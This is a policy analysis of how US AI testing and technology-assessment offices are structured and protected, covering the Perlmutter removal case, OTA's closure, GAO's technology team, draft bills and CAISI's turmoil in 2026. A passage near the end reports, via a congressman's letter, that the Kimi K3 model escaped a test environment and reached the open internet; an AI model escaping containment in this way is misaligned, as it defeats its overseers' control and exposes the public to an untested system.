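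Trump then used the Vacancies Act to name Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, and Blanche named another Justice Department official as acting Register. By Perlmutter's account, nobody at the Library recognized Blanche's appointment, and she kept working. Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen, had already taken over as acting Librarian under the Library's own rules.

Perlmutter sued, alleging that Trump had dismissed her because he disagreed with the report. No court has yet decided whether that was the reason. In July 2025 Judge Timothy Kelly refused to protect her job during the lawsuit, without ruling on whether the dismissal was lawful. He relied on an emergency order in which the Supreme Court had said that letting a dismissed official keep using executive power harms the government more than losing the job harms the official.

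The D.C. Circuit reversed that result by two votes to one on September 10, 2025, in *Perlmutter v. Blanche*. Judge Florence Pan, joined by Judge J. Michelle Childs, reasoned that when a statute doesn't say who may remove an official, the power belongs to whoever appoints that official, in this case the Librarian. The majority concluded that Blanche was probably not a valid Librarian, because the Vacancies Act covers only an "Executive agency" and federal employment law repeatedly lists the Library separately from executive agencies.

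Pan also thought Perlmutter's situation was unusual enough to justify keeping her in office. The Register mainly advises Congress and works under close supervision, so she probably does not hold substantial executive power. Pan compared the dismissal to a president trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk.

Judge Justin Walker dissented. He pointed out that the Register examines copyright claims, makes rules and has some oversight of the judges who set royalty rates. The same court had said in 2024 that the Library is part of the executive branch when it regulates copyright. Walker thought it made no difference how much executive power the Register used, because the Supreme Court's emergency orders covered any dismissed officer who used it. He also thought it did not help Perlmutter that her dismissal might be unlawful, since the Supreme Court had been discussing officers who were "wrongfully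 removed".

The administration asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The justices waited until they had decided the cases about the FTC and the Federal Reserve, then refused the request in two sentences on June 30, 2026. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* reported that the order was "not a ruling on the merits".

Perlmutter remains in office. In July, Judge Kelly asked both sides for further written arguments. In the fall, the administration urged the appeals court to let it remove her while the case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. Neither court is known to have made a final ruling by early December.

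### What still protects the Register

Pan's argument about the Vacancies Act looks stronger than her argument about executive power, as law professor Blake Reid argues in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026). *Trump v. Slaughter* counts rulemaking and in-house decisions as executive work, and the Copyright Office does both. But no statute stops the president from dismissing the Librarian, so a court has no protection to strike down. The administration's difficulty is that the Senate never confirmed Blanche as Librarian.

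If the Senate confirmed a new Librarian who shared Trump's view of the AI report, that Librarian could therefore dismiss Perlmutter on the first day, and Reid thinks she would then have no case. Hayden had no comparable protection, because the president appoints the Librarian and the statute does not limit removal. Congress founded the Library in 1800 and has long treated it as its own, but Reid attributes its apparent independence to decades of restraint by presidents.

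### Two AI offices, one with a license to issue

Suppose Congress creates an AI assessment office and lets its own leaders choose the director, as they do at CBO. The staff test models that developers volunteer, and the director reports the results to committees. If a president tried to dismiss the director over an unwelcome report, the director should win in court. The president would have no appointment power to rely on, and the office would exercise no executive power for him to supervise. Even the *Slaughter* majority accepted that Congress may have agencies to assist it.

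Suppose Congress also has the same office license the independent verification organizations that would check AI developers. The staff approve one applicant and reject another for lack of experience, and the rejected company sues. It argues that choosing who may perform a legally required audit is executive work, which nobody appointed by congressional leaders may do. The company would very likely win under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision on the Federal Election Commission.

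Congress could respond by having the president appoint the director, with Senate consent. The president would then claim the right to dismiss the director too, and the licensing work would support that claim. Under Walker's reasoning, even a small licensing program might be enough, while under Pan's, a court would ask how much of the director's job was licensing. Since *Slaughter*, it is safer to assume that Walker's view will prevail.

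A court that found the combination unlawful could take away the licensing power and leave the director protected, much as the Court did in *Bowsher v. Synar*, where the Comptroller General lost the power over budget cuts. Or it could leave the power and let the president dismiss the director, as in *Slaughter*. Reid notes that Justice Sotomayor raised this choice about the Copyright Office during the *Slaughter* argument. For the AI office, the second remedy would be much worse, because the president would gain control of its testing and advice as well as its licensing.

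Congress could avoid the problem by giving licensing to Commerce from the start and letting its own office publish an opinion on each applicant. If legislators still combine the two jobs, they should add a clause that moves licensing to Commerce if a court objects. Legislators should be equally careful about giving the office minor duties, such as setting fees that companies must pay, which are easy to add to a bill and could later give a president grounds to dismiss the office's head.

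### The Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act

A bill by Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, would separate advice from regulation in roughly this way. The House passed it on June 8, 2026, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026).

Under the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, the president would no longer choose the Librarian of Congress or the head of the Government Publishing Office, which prints federal documents. The senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's administration committee would jointly recommend three people. The Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders would then choose one by majority vote. The same four leaders could dismiss the official at any time, for any reason.

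This rule gives more protection than it first seems to. Each chamber supplies one leader from each party, so the four are normally two Republicans and two Democrats, and neither party can reach the three-vote majority alone. However, a tied vote could leave the post vacant for a long time, though the bill lets the Librarian's deputy run the Library meanwhile.

The bill would also take the Copyright Office away from the Librarian and make the Register a presidential appointee with a ten-year term. Committee leaders would recommend three candidates, whom the president "may consider". Because the bill does not limit the president's power to dismiss the Register, it would give future presidents the control over the office that Trump claimed in 2025, and Congress would lose its independent adviser on AI and copyright. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained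 on Techdirt's *copyright office* page that the change would make an influential office much more political.

The bill does not cover GAO. First Branch Forecast's *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office* argued that Congress should have traded the Copyright Office for control of GAO instead. A separate House bill, H.R. 6517, would change how the Comptroller General is chosen and require three-fifths of both chambers to remove a Librarian of Congress.

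The Senate had not passed Griffith's bill by early September, when LegiScan's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* page still listed the House text as the latest. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

### Pressure from Congress

Staff at an agency free of presidential control can still face pressure from the legislators they advise. In September 2012 the Congressional Research Service withdrew a report after Senate Republicans objected to it. An economist there had found little sign that cutting the top tax rates made the economy grow. The service reissued the report that December, after the presidential election.

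CBO's director is the easiest of these officials to replace. When Republicans gained control of both chambers in 2015, they did not reappoint Douglas Elmendorf, whom Democrats had chosen, and picked Keith Hall, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House. Two years later, Hall's staff estimated that the Republican health care bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade. Griffith, the sponsor of the 2026 bill, then proposed abolishing the 89-job CBO division that estimates what bills would cost. The House rejected the idea by more than two to one.

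Hall's case is encouraging, since his party's leaders had appointed him and could have dismissed him with a vote in one chamber. It also suggests that a reputation for reporting numbers honestly gives an adviser some protection. A new AI office would not have that reputation, and its first unwelcome finding might concern a company that employs thousands in a committee chair's state.

Rules about dismissal don't stop legislators from also punishing an agency through its budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's funding by about half, though the final law kept it level. Congress closed OTA by withdrawing its funding, without dismissing anyone.

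Dismissal by the president is the quicker of the two dangers, because one person can order it at any time. Congressional pressure usually needs a majority, and members of the other party can object in public before the vote. For an AI office that only advises, the four-leader rule in Griffith's bill would guard against both dangers better than CBO's rule does. Congress could strengthen that protection by letting the director publish findings without a committee's approval, so that legislators who disliked a result could not suppress it.

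## Why did the Office of Technology Assessment close, and what has taken its place?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed because the Republicans who had just won control of Congress wanted to cut Congress's own budget first, and OTA was small and had few defenders. Its founding law is still in force, but the office has had no money since early 1996. A team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) now does much of the work OTA did.

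### How the office worked

In the 1960s, the officials who wanted money for a new technology were often the only people who could explain it to Congress. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that legislators were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress created OTA that year to give itself its own experts.

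OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board hired the director for a six-year term and could dismiss the director early.

Under U.S. law, an OTA study could begin only if a committee chair requested it, the board ordered it, or the director started it after consulting the board. A chair could forward a request from the committee's senior minority member, but ordinary members had no right to request a study. Graves and Schuman note that OTA still received far more requests than it could handle.

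A few OTA employees ran each study and hired outside specialists for subjects they did not know well. An advisory panel of academics, company representatives and interest groups critiqued the plan and the drafts. Other outsiders then reviewed the text, and the board voted on whether to release it, though a vote for release did not mean that members agreed with the conclusions. The committee that had requested the study received it, and the public could usually read it too, unless it contained classified material or the board had legal grounds to withhold it. Each report described options for Congress and their likely effects but did not recommend one.

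OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped the agency's permanent staff at 143 for its last decade, and contractors brought the total to around 200 in the early 1990s. OTA produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to short background papers.

Some of these led directly to laws. After OTA studies suggested that Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, would save money by covering pneumonia vaccines and Pap smears, Congress added coverage for both.

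### The fight over missile defense

OTA's best-known fight began after President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983. OTA commissioned Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, to assess whether beam weapons in space could provide one. Carter concluded in 1984 that a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote a prospect to build national policy on.

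Experts from the Pentagon's missile defense office and the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory disputed Carter's technical work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit Reagan's program and of revealing sensitive information. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review the paper. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense.

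Carter's main conclusion has held up well, since no country has yet built a shield that could stop a large nuclear attack. But OTA lost support because of the paper. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office over missile defense in 1988, and Graves and Schuman list Republican resentment of this work among the reasons it closed in 1995. An AI office could expect similar treatment if it reported, even correctly, that a president's favorite program would not work.

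### The bar on laboratories

Under the 1972 Act, OTA "shall not, itself, operate any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities." This restriction is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 2, The Congress*. It did OTA little harm, because its staff mostly gathered and weighed other people's research. It would be a bigger problem for an office that studied AI, because often nobody knows what a new model can do until somebody runs the right test.

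It is unclear how much testing the bar would prevent. An analyst who typed questions into a public chatbot would probably not be operating a test facility. Staff would almost certainly be operating one if they ran an unreleased model on the office's own secure servers with its safeguards switched off. Renting the same computing power from a cloud company would be harder to classify, so a cautious director would ask the board first.

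The word "itself" limits the bar to what OTA does directly, so OTA could have others run tests for it. The Act lets OTA sign contracts with universities, companies and federal agencies, and lets executive departments lend it staff. A revived OTA could design a biological test and pay a university to run it, if the developer gave the university access to the model. It could also ask the Commerce Department's AI testing center to run the test, but then Congress would again rely on the executive branch for its facts.

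Congress could lift the ban on OTA operating laboratories by deleting one sentence from the office's statute. The ban does not apply to GAO, whose technologists have already operated a laboratory for testing computer security.

### How Congress closed it

In November 1994, Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut its committee staff by a third. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate one of Congress's own agencies so that his party would have the moral authority to demand deeper cuts elsewhere. OTA was the easiest target because it received less than 1% of Congress's budget and its main clients were committees that were losing staff themselves.

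Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House bill that funds Congress, left OTA out of it. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glassmaker Corning, proposed moving a smaller OTA into the Library of Congress with $15 million. On June 21, 1995, the House adopted Houghton's wording by 228 votes to 201, then rejected the whole proposal to save OTA by 214 to 213. Democrats said that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote, according to the American Institute of Physics report *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995).

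The leaders agreed to hold the vote again the next day. Packard warned that the money would come from the Library's budget, forcing the Library to stop cataloging a quarter of its new holdings. The House approved the rescue anyway, 220 to 204, as the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows.

The Senate, however, rejected a similar plan by 54 votes to 45 on July 20, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, had proposed it with the support of two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens. A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close the office. Members then had to accept or reject a single bill containing Congress's entire budget, and few would vote it down to save OTA.

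OTA's staff stopped work at the end of September. President Bill Clinton vetoed the bill a few days later for a reason unrelated to OTA, saying Congress should not take care of its own business before the people's. He signed an identical version on November 19. According to the Congressional Record (1995), the bill provided $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, including severance pay.

### Were the critics right?

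OTA's critics argued that it cost too much, duplicated other agencies' work, took too long and favored liberals.

The cost argument for closing OTA was the weakest. Closing it saved about $22 million a year from a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion. When Senator Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, called OTA a "luxury", Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, replied that one OTA study had saved $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration. Grassley also credited OTA's warnings with helping to save $60 billion on a program to make synthetic fuels. That gives OTA too much credit, since falling oil prices had also weakened the case for synthetic fuels, but a tiny share of those savings would have covered OTA's cost.

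Packard thought that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do OTA's studies. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that Congress was likely to cut the other agencies too. Congress did cut them, and from 1994 to 1996 GAO lost about a fifth of its staff and the Congressional Research Service lost about an eighth.

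The critics had a point about some of OTA's subjects. One senator complained that a report on estimates of national health spending had very little to do with technology (Congressional Record, 1995).

Some legislators expected the National Academies, a private organization of leading scientists, to fill the gap. Congress requested 59 studies from the Academies in 1997 and 1998, more than twice the usual number, but requests had returned to normal by 2002. The Academies' studies took about 18 months on average, as OTA's had, and arranging the contract often added six to nine months.

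The complaint about speed was fair. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, said OTA's reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. OTA's staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote shorter memos, which helped. But by the time an 18-month study of frontier AI models appeared, most of the models it had examined would be out of date. An AI office would need to publish early findings and update them.

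The charge of bias is harder to judge. In a 1980 book, the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of concentrating on Senator Ted Kennedy's interests and agreeing with his views. OTA's defenders could point to its board, which was evenly divided between the parties, and to Grassley and Stevens, two Republicans who had served on the board and fought to keep the office. However, Democrats chaired every House committee from OTA's creation until 1995, so they decided which questions those committees asked. Even an impartial answer can help the party that chose the question. Letting the senior minority member of each committee request studies directly would have made OTA more useful to Republicans.

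The main argument for closing OTA was that it would make cuts elsewhere easier to defend. At a hearing in April 1995, David Mason of the Heritage Foundation said OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies, but he wanted Congress to abolish it for this reason. Faster reports and a wider choice of questions might have won OTA more support, but they would not have answered this argument.

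### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, which is still in the U.S. Code. To reopen OTA, Congress would have to fund it and appoint a new board, which would then hire a director. Congress has revived another agency by restoring its funding. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, lost its funding in 1995, and Congress revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

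The House has voted several times on restoring OTA or building a substitute.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $30 million for a technology assessment center in GAO | Lost, 115–252 |
| 2016 | $2.5 million to restart OTA | Lost, 179–223 |
| 2017 | $2.5 million to restart OTA | Lost, 191–236 |
| 2018 | Money to restart OTA | Lost, 195–217 |
| 2019 | $6 million to restart OTA | Passed the House as part of a spending bill, but the final law left it out |

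AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) reports the 2004 result, and Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports the 2017 and 2018 results. Support grew over these years, and the House approved the money once Democrats controlled the chamber.

Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, also introduced bills in 2019 to fix OTA's old faults. Takano tried again in the 2023–2024 Congress. The Office of Rep. Takano's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* would let any member request a study and let staff give briefings and technical help without waiting for the board. It would also require staff to share preliminary findings. These changes would address the complaints that the office was slow and served only committee chairs.

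By then, expanding GAO had become an alternative to reviving OTA. At a 2019 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020), the committee's chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, said GAO was "still far from filling the gap". Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, warned against looking back "with rose colored glasses" and noted that Congress was already paying GAO to expand. The National Academy of Public Administration, which had just studied the question for Congress, did not evaluate reviving OTA because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO instead.

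### GAO's technology team

GAO began doing technology assessments on a trial basis. In 2001, appropriators told it to spend up to $500,000 on one, and GAO chose to study the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. It published only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020.

In January 2019, GAO set up a separate Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It started with 49 people and has since grown to more than 100. GAO's plan allowed for as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. That comparison slightly overstates GAO's capacity for technology assessment, because the team also audits federal science programs and advises on the cost of large projects.

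The team has studied AI since before the current boom and produced a 2019 report on its use in drug development. In April 2025 it assessed the environmental and human effects of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It had trouble reaching firm conclusions, partly because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose important technical details. That September it published a short guide to AI agents, which is closer to the quick help OTA's critics wanted.

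The team benefits from GAO's reputation and size. But GAO is mainly an organization of auditors, who are trained to check whether a program followed its rules and spent its money well. Judging what a technology might do in five years takes different skills and more tolerance for uncertainty. The Washington Post's editorial board raised this concern in 2018, and some supporters of OTA still doubt that GAO's culture can adapt.

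GAO's team has no statute of its own, whereas OTA's is still in effect even though the office has no staff. Congress has asked for the team's work mainly in the reports that accompany spending bills. A future Comptroller General could shrink the team or merge it into another part of GAO without a vote in Congress.

### The Tech FUTURES and Tech CONNECT drafts

Two draft bills published in July 2026 would give Congress's technology advisers a firmer legal basis. Both come from a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security.

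The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Comptroller General to keep GAO's technology team. It would guarantee the team's staff "complete research independence" and let GAO hire specialists in AI and other fields outside the normal civil service rules. Any member of Congress could ask the team for help, and the team would also look for important trends unprompted. The draft gives the team no new right to see companies' records, so it would not solve the problem the team had in 2025.

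The draft would authorize $13.4 million a year. GAO spends more than $200,000 per employee on average, so this amount would pay for fewer than 70 people. The rest of the team would still depend on GAO's general budget. After ten years, Congress would have to decide whether to renew the team's legal authority.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser. The Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from GAO's technology team and three from the Congressional Research Service. The adviser would serve a renewable five-year term, with a deputy from the other agency. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by resolution, as it can CBO's director.

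The adviser's staff would direct questions to the right experts, arrange monthly briefings and help committees recruit technologists. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended an office like this in 2019, after concluding that Congress had too few people able to use the advice it already received. Helping Congress use that advice is a sensible goal, but the office would not provide a new source of evidence about AI models. In its summary of the proposal, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology listed the bill as available for introduction in both chambers and invited members to sponsor it.

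### How safe is an office that works for Congress?

A new congressional majority closed OTA in less than a year, through one round of annual spending decisions. No president could have closed it alone, because legislators ran it and chose its director.

Congress can close an office more easily by withholding its funding than by repealing the law that created it. Repealing the 1972 Act would have required a separate bill and a debate about whether Congress needed scientific advice. OTA's opponents only had to keep its funding out of a bill that Congress had to pass anyway. OTA's supporters won in the House, but they also needed the Senate's agreement and didn't get it. In 2019 the House again voted to fund OTA, but the final law left the funding out.

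GAO's team is better protected against the kind of defunding that closed OTA in 1995, because it belongs to a large agency that most committees use. The Tech FUTURES draft might weaken that protection slightly by requiring GAO to list the team as a separate item in its budget request. A separate item would stop a Comptroller General from cutting the team's funding unnoticed, but it would also give appropriators an obvious figure to cut. The draft should still keep the requirement, because members who value the team can defend its budget only if they can see it.

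Congress could fund an AI office for several years at a time, which would keep it open through a hostile majority's first budget. A later Congress could still take back any unspent money. The office would be safer if members of both parties relied on it, which is a good reason to let the minority request studies from the start.

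## What happened to AI testing inside the Commerce Department?

The Commerce Department's AI testing center has operated under two presidents and had three names. Its agreements now cover five leading developers, up from two in 2024. In 2026, however, White House officials became more involved in running it, including deciding what its staff could publish. Some of this happened because the center is part of the executive branch, but its small budget and the lack of a statute also left it weak.

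### From safety institute to CAISI

The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden signed his main AI order on October 30 of that year. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the institute in 2024. They agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. Staff still published some results, including those from a pre-release test they ran with their British counterparts.

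The institute outlasted Biden's order, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios reported that CAISI was expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development. According to NIST, its staff now have the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. But they continued to test models. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan also told them to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and that September they published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

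### Five agreements and a deleted page

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without certain limits. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Commerce picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

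On May 5 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the best public description of how the testing works. Staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing on classified systems. Commerce had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

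The announcement disappeared from the website within a week. Officials told staff to take it down and gave no explanation, a source told Axios (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Months later, sources told Gold that it was removed because the White House had said it would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign (*‘It feels like early COVID’*).

Deleting the page did not necessarily end the testing, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted at the time. In late August, Gold still described the center's agreements as existing. But in early December, NIST's list of the center's news did not include the announcement.

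The deletion was part of a dispute over who should test AI models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House, had proposed a separate testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. Uren (2026) argued in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that the intelligence agencies should help because they understand hacking, but should not be responsible for all of the testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, has no special expertise in biological or chemical weapons. Some officials also worried that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate work with companies.

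### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it that day, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. By the time he signed it on June 2, officials had dropped the idea of mandatory reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the NSA, and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency in charge. The order gives them 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials, none of them from Commerce. NIST's director has only a consulting role in the wider program, and the order does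 not mention CAISI.

A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can refuse, and the order expressly does not authorize a license or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that important models could go unexamined if their developers declined. It also noted that the order relied on existing funding.

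Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's own assessments and may never hear the results. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". But the order attaches no duties to the label, and the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that its developer would not share.

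The order deals almost entirely with hacking, so CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons could continue much as before. But other agencies now led the work on hacking, the risk that worried the White House most, and they did not settle who was in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent two weeks after the signing. In late August, developers were still unsure which types of models the government would review.

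### Did the center stop publishing?

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. The officials included Cairncross, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

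That concern is a fair reason to withhold some details, since a report on how a model breaks into a particular kind of system could help a criminal do the same. Gold reported that the center's staff also had to stay out of meetings with other agencies, which that concern does not explain.

Yet the center was publishing again within six weeks. On July 17 NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on the Chinese model. Testers judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14.

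In November the Associated Press nevertheless reported, in the story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research. Taken literally, that is too broad. The pause most likely now applies mainly to American models. Every model evaluation on NIST's list since June concerns a Chinese model, and none reports tests of an unreleased model from an American developer. No official has publicly explained the pause's limits, so this is an inference from what the center has and hasn't published.

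The center had published little about American models in the previous year either. NIST's list for June 2025 to June 2026 includes evaluations of DeepSeek's models but none devoted to an American model, although staff had completed those 40 evaluations by then. The pause may therefore have kept fewer reports from the public than the headlines suggested, but it took the decision about publishing away from the people who ran the tests.

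The center has also continued to publish guidance since its second renaming. It has issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and has drafted a guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do. The public may comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the pause in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's larger role but wanted the center to keep its mission and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that the center's earlier reports had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks later and gave Budd part of what he wanted,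 though nothing public shows that his letter was the reason.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to complain that the center was still evaluating Chinese models but had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on their censorship and propaganda (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The Action Plan had asked for this work, although it told the center to publish only "as appropriate". A report on hacking might help attackers, but it is hard to see the danger in reporting that a Chinese chatbot repeats Communist Party positions.

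Khanna also asked Lutnick to explain the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted page and the blocked reports. He argued that the center needed a permanent leader while Chinese models were improving so quickly. He noted that Kimi K3 had recently escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

### The Mythos decision

Export controls on two Anthropic models tested the center's influence in the summer. Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public in April because the model was so good at finding security flaws, then released a public version called Fable in June. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw both, because officials were concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. They lifted the controls about two weeks later.

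CAISI was in the same department as the officials who imposed the controls. Its staff had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and Fall had received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among senior officials, business leaders and others whom the president listened to.

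According to Mitchell, Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was accurate, Commerce had restricted the models on grounds its own testers doubted. The center was not publishing its reviews, so outsiders had only Anthropic's word for this.

### Who runs the center now?

Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out. The public record does not show which account is right.

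Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who became NIST director on June 30, took over as acting head of the center while continuing to run the rest of NIST. The center still had no permanent director in early November, and there was no known appointment as of early December.

The center took its present name, CAISSI, after Trump's terminology order of September 29. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. In May, Cairncross had wanted to put the rival testing center under that director,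 but there is no public sign that the plan has been revived.

The administration planned to move the three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the October 12 story by The Information that Reuters relayed. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, the arrangement began in about April, before the page deletion and the publication pause, which would explain why a White House official was giving instructions to Commerce staff.

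In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not name. Neither report establishes that the center has legally moved, and in late November its own page still listed it as part of NIST.

In early December 2026, the center was formally part of Commerce and had an acting director, but at least some of its senior staff apparently also answered to the White House. It had about 30 employees in late August. Congress gives it $10 million a year. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million because the center could also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Its British counterpart has several times as much money.

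### The case for working closer to the White House

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce were the reason for moving the center's leaders closer to where officials make decisions about AI. The administration also argues that many agencies should share AI oversight because the technology affects so many industries. Some people in Washington defend its reluctance to set firm rules, saying that such rules could soon be out of date.

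The fight over Mythos gives some support to the argument for keeping testers close to decision-makers, since good test results made little difference when the testers were far from them. A tester who worked beside Cairncross every day would have a better chance of correcting a mistake before it became policy.

Others told the Associated Press that closeness could bring the center more money too. That is possible, since a White House office can ask for more in the president's annual budget, but Congress makes the final decision.

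Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result. Muting is a more realistic worry after the June pause, especially since Cairncross helped order it and would supervise the officials who moved. The White House also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and Trump had delayed his voluntary testing order for fear of slowing them down. Testers at the White House would therefore be reporting bad results to people with a strong reason not to want them.

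A formal move could also make the center's work harder for Congress to examine, as GAO's failed lawsuit over Cheney's energy task force suggests.

### What the executive branch explains

Several of the center's troubles would have been unlikely in an office that worked for Congress, while others could have happened almost anywhere.

| What happened | Main cause | Would a statute have helped? |
|---|---|---|
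| The White House removed Burns | Presidential control of the executive branch | Only if it included removal protection that courts upheld |
| Officials changed the center's name and mission | No statute | Yes, for whatever the law specified |
| Officials deleted the page and paused reports | Presidential control, with no legal duty to publish | Yes, if it required publication |
| The NSA got the power to decide which models are covered | Presidential control, with no statute giving the job to the center | Yes, if it gave the center that decision |
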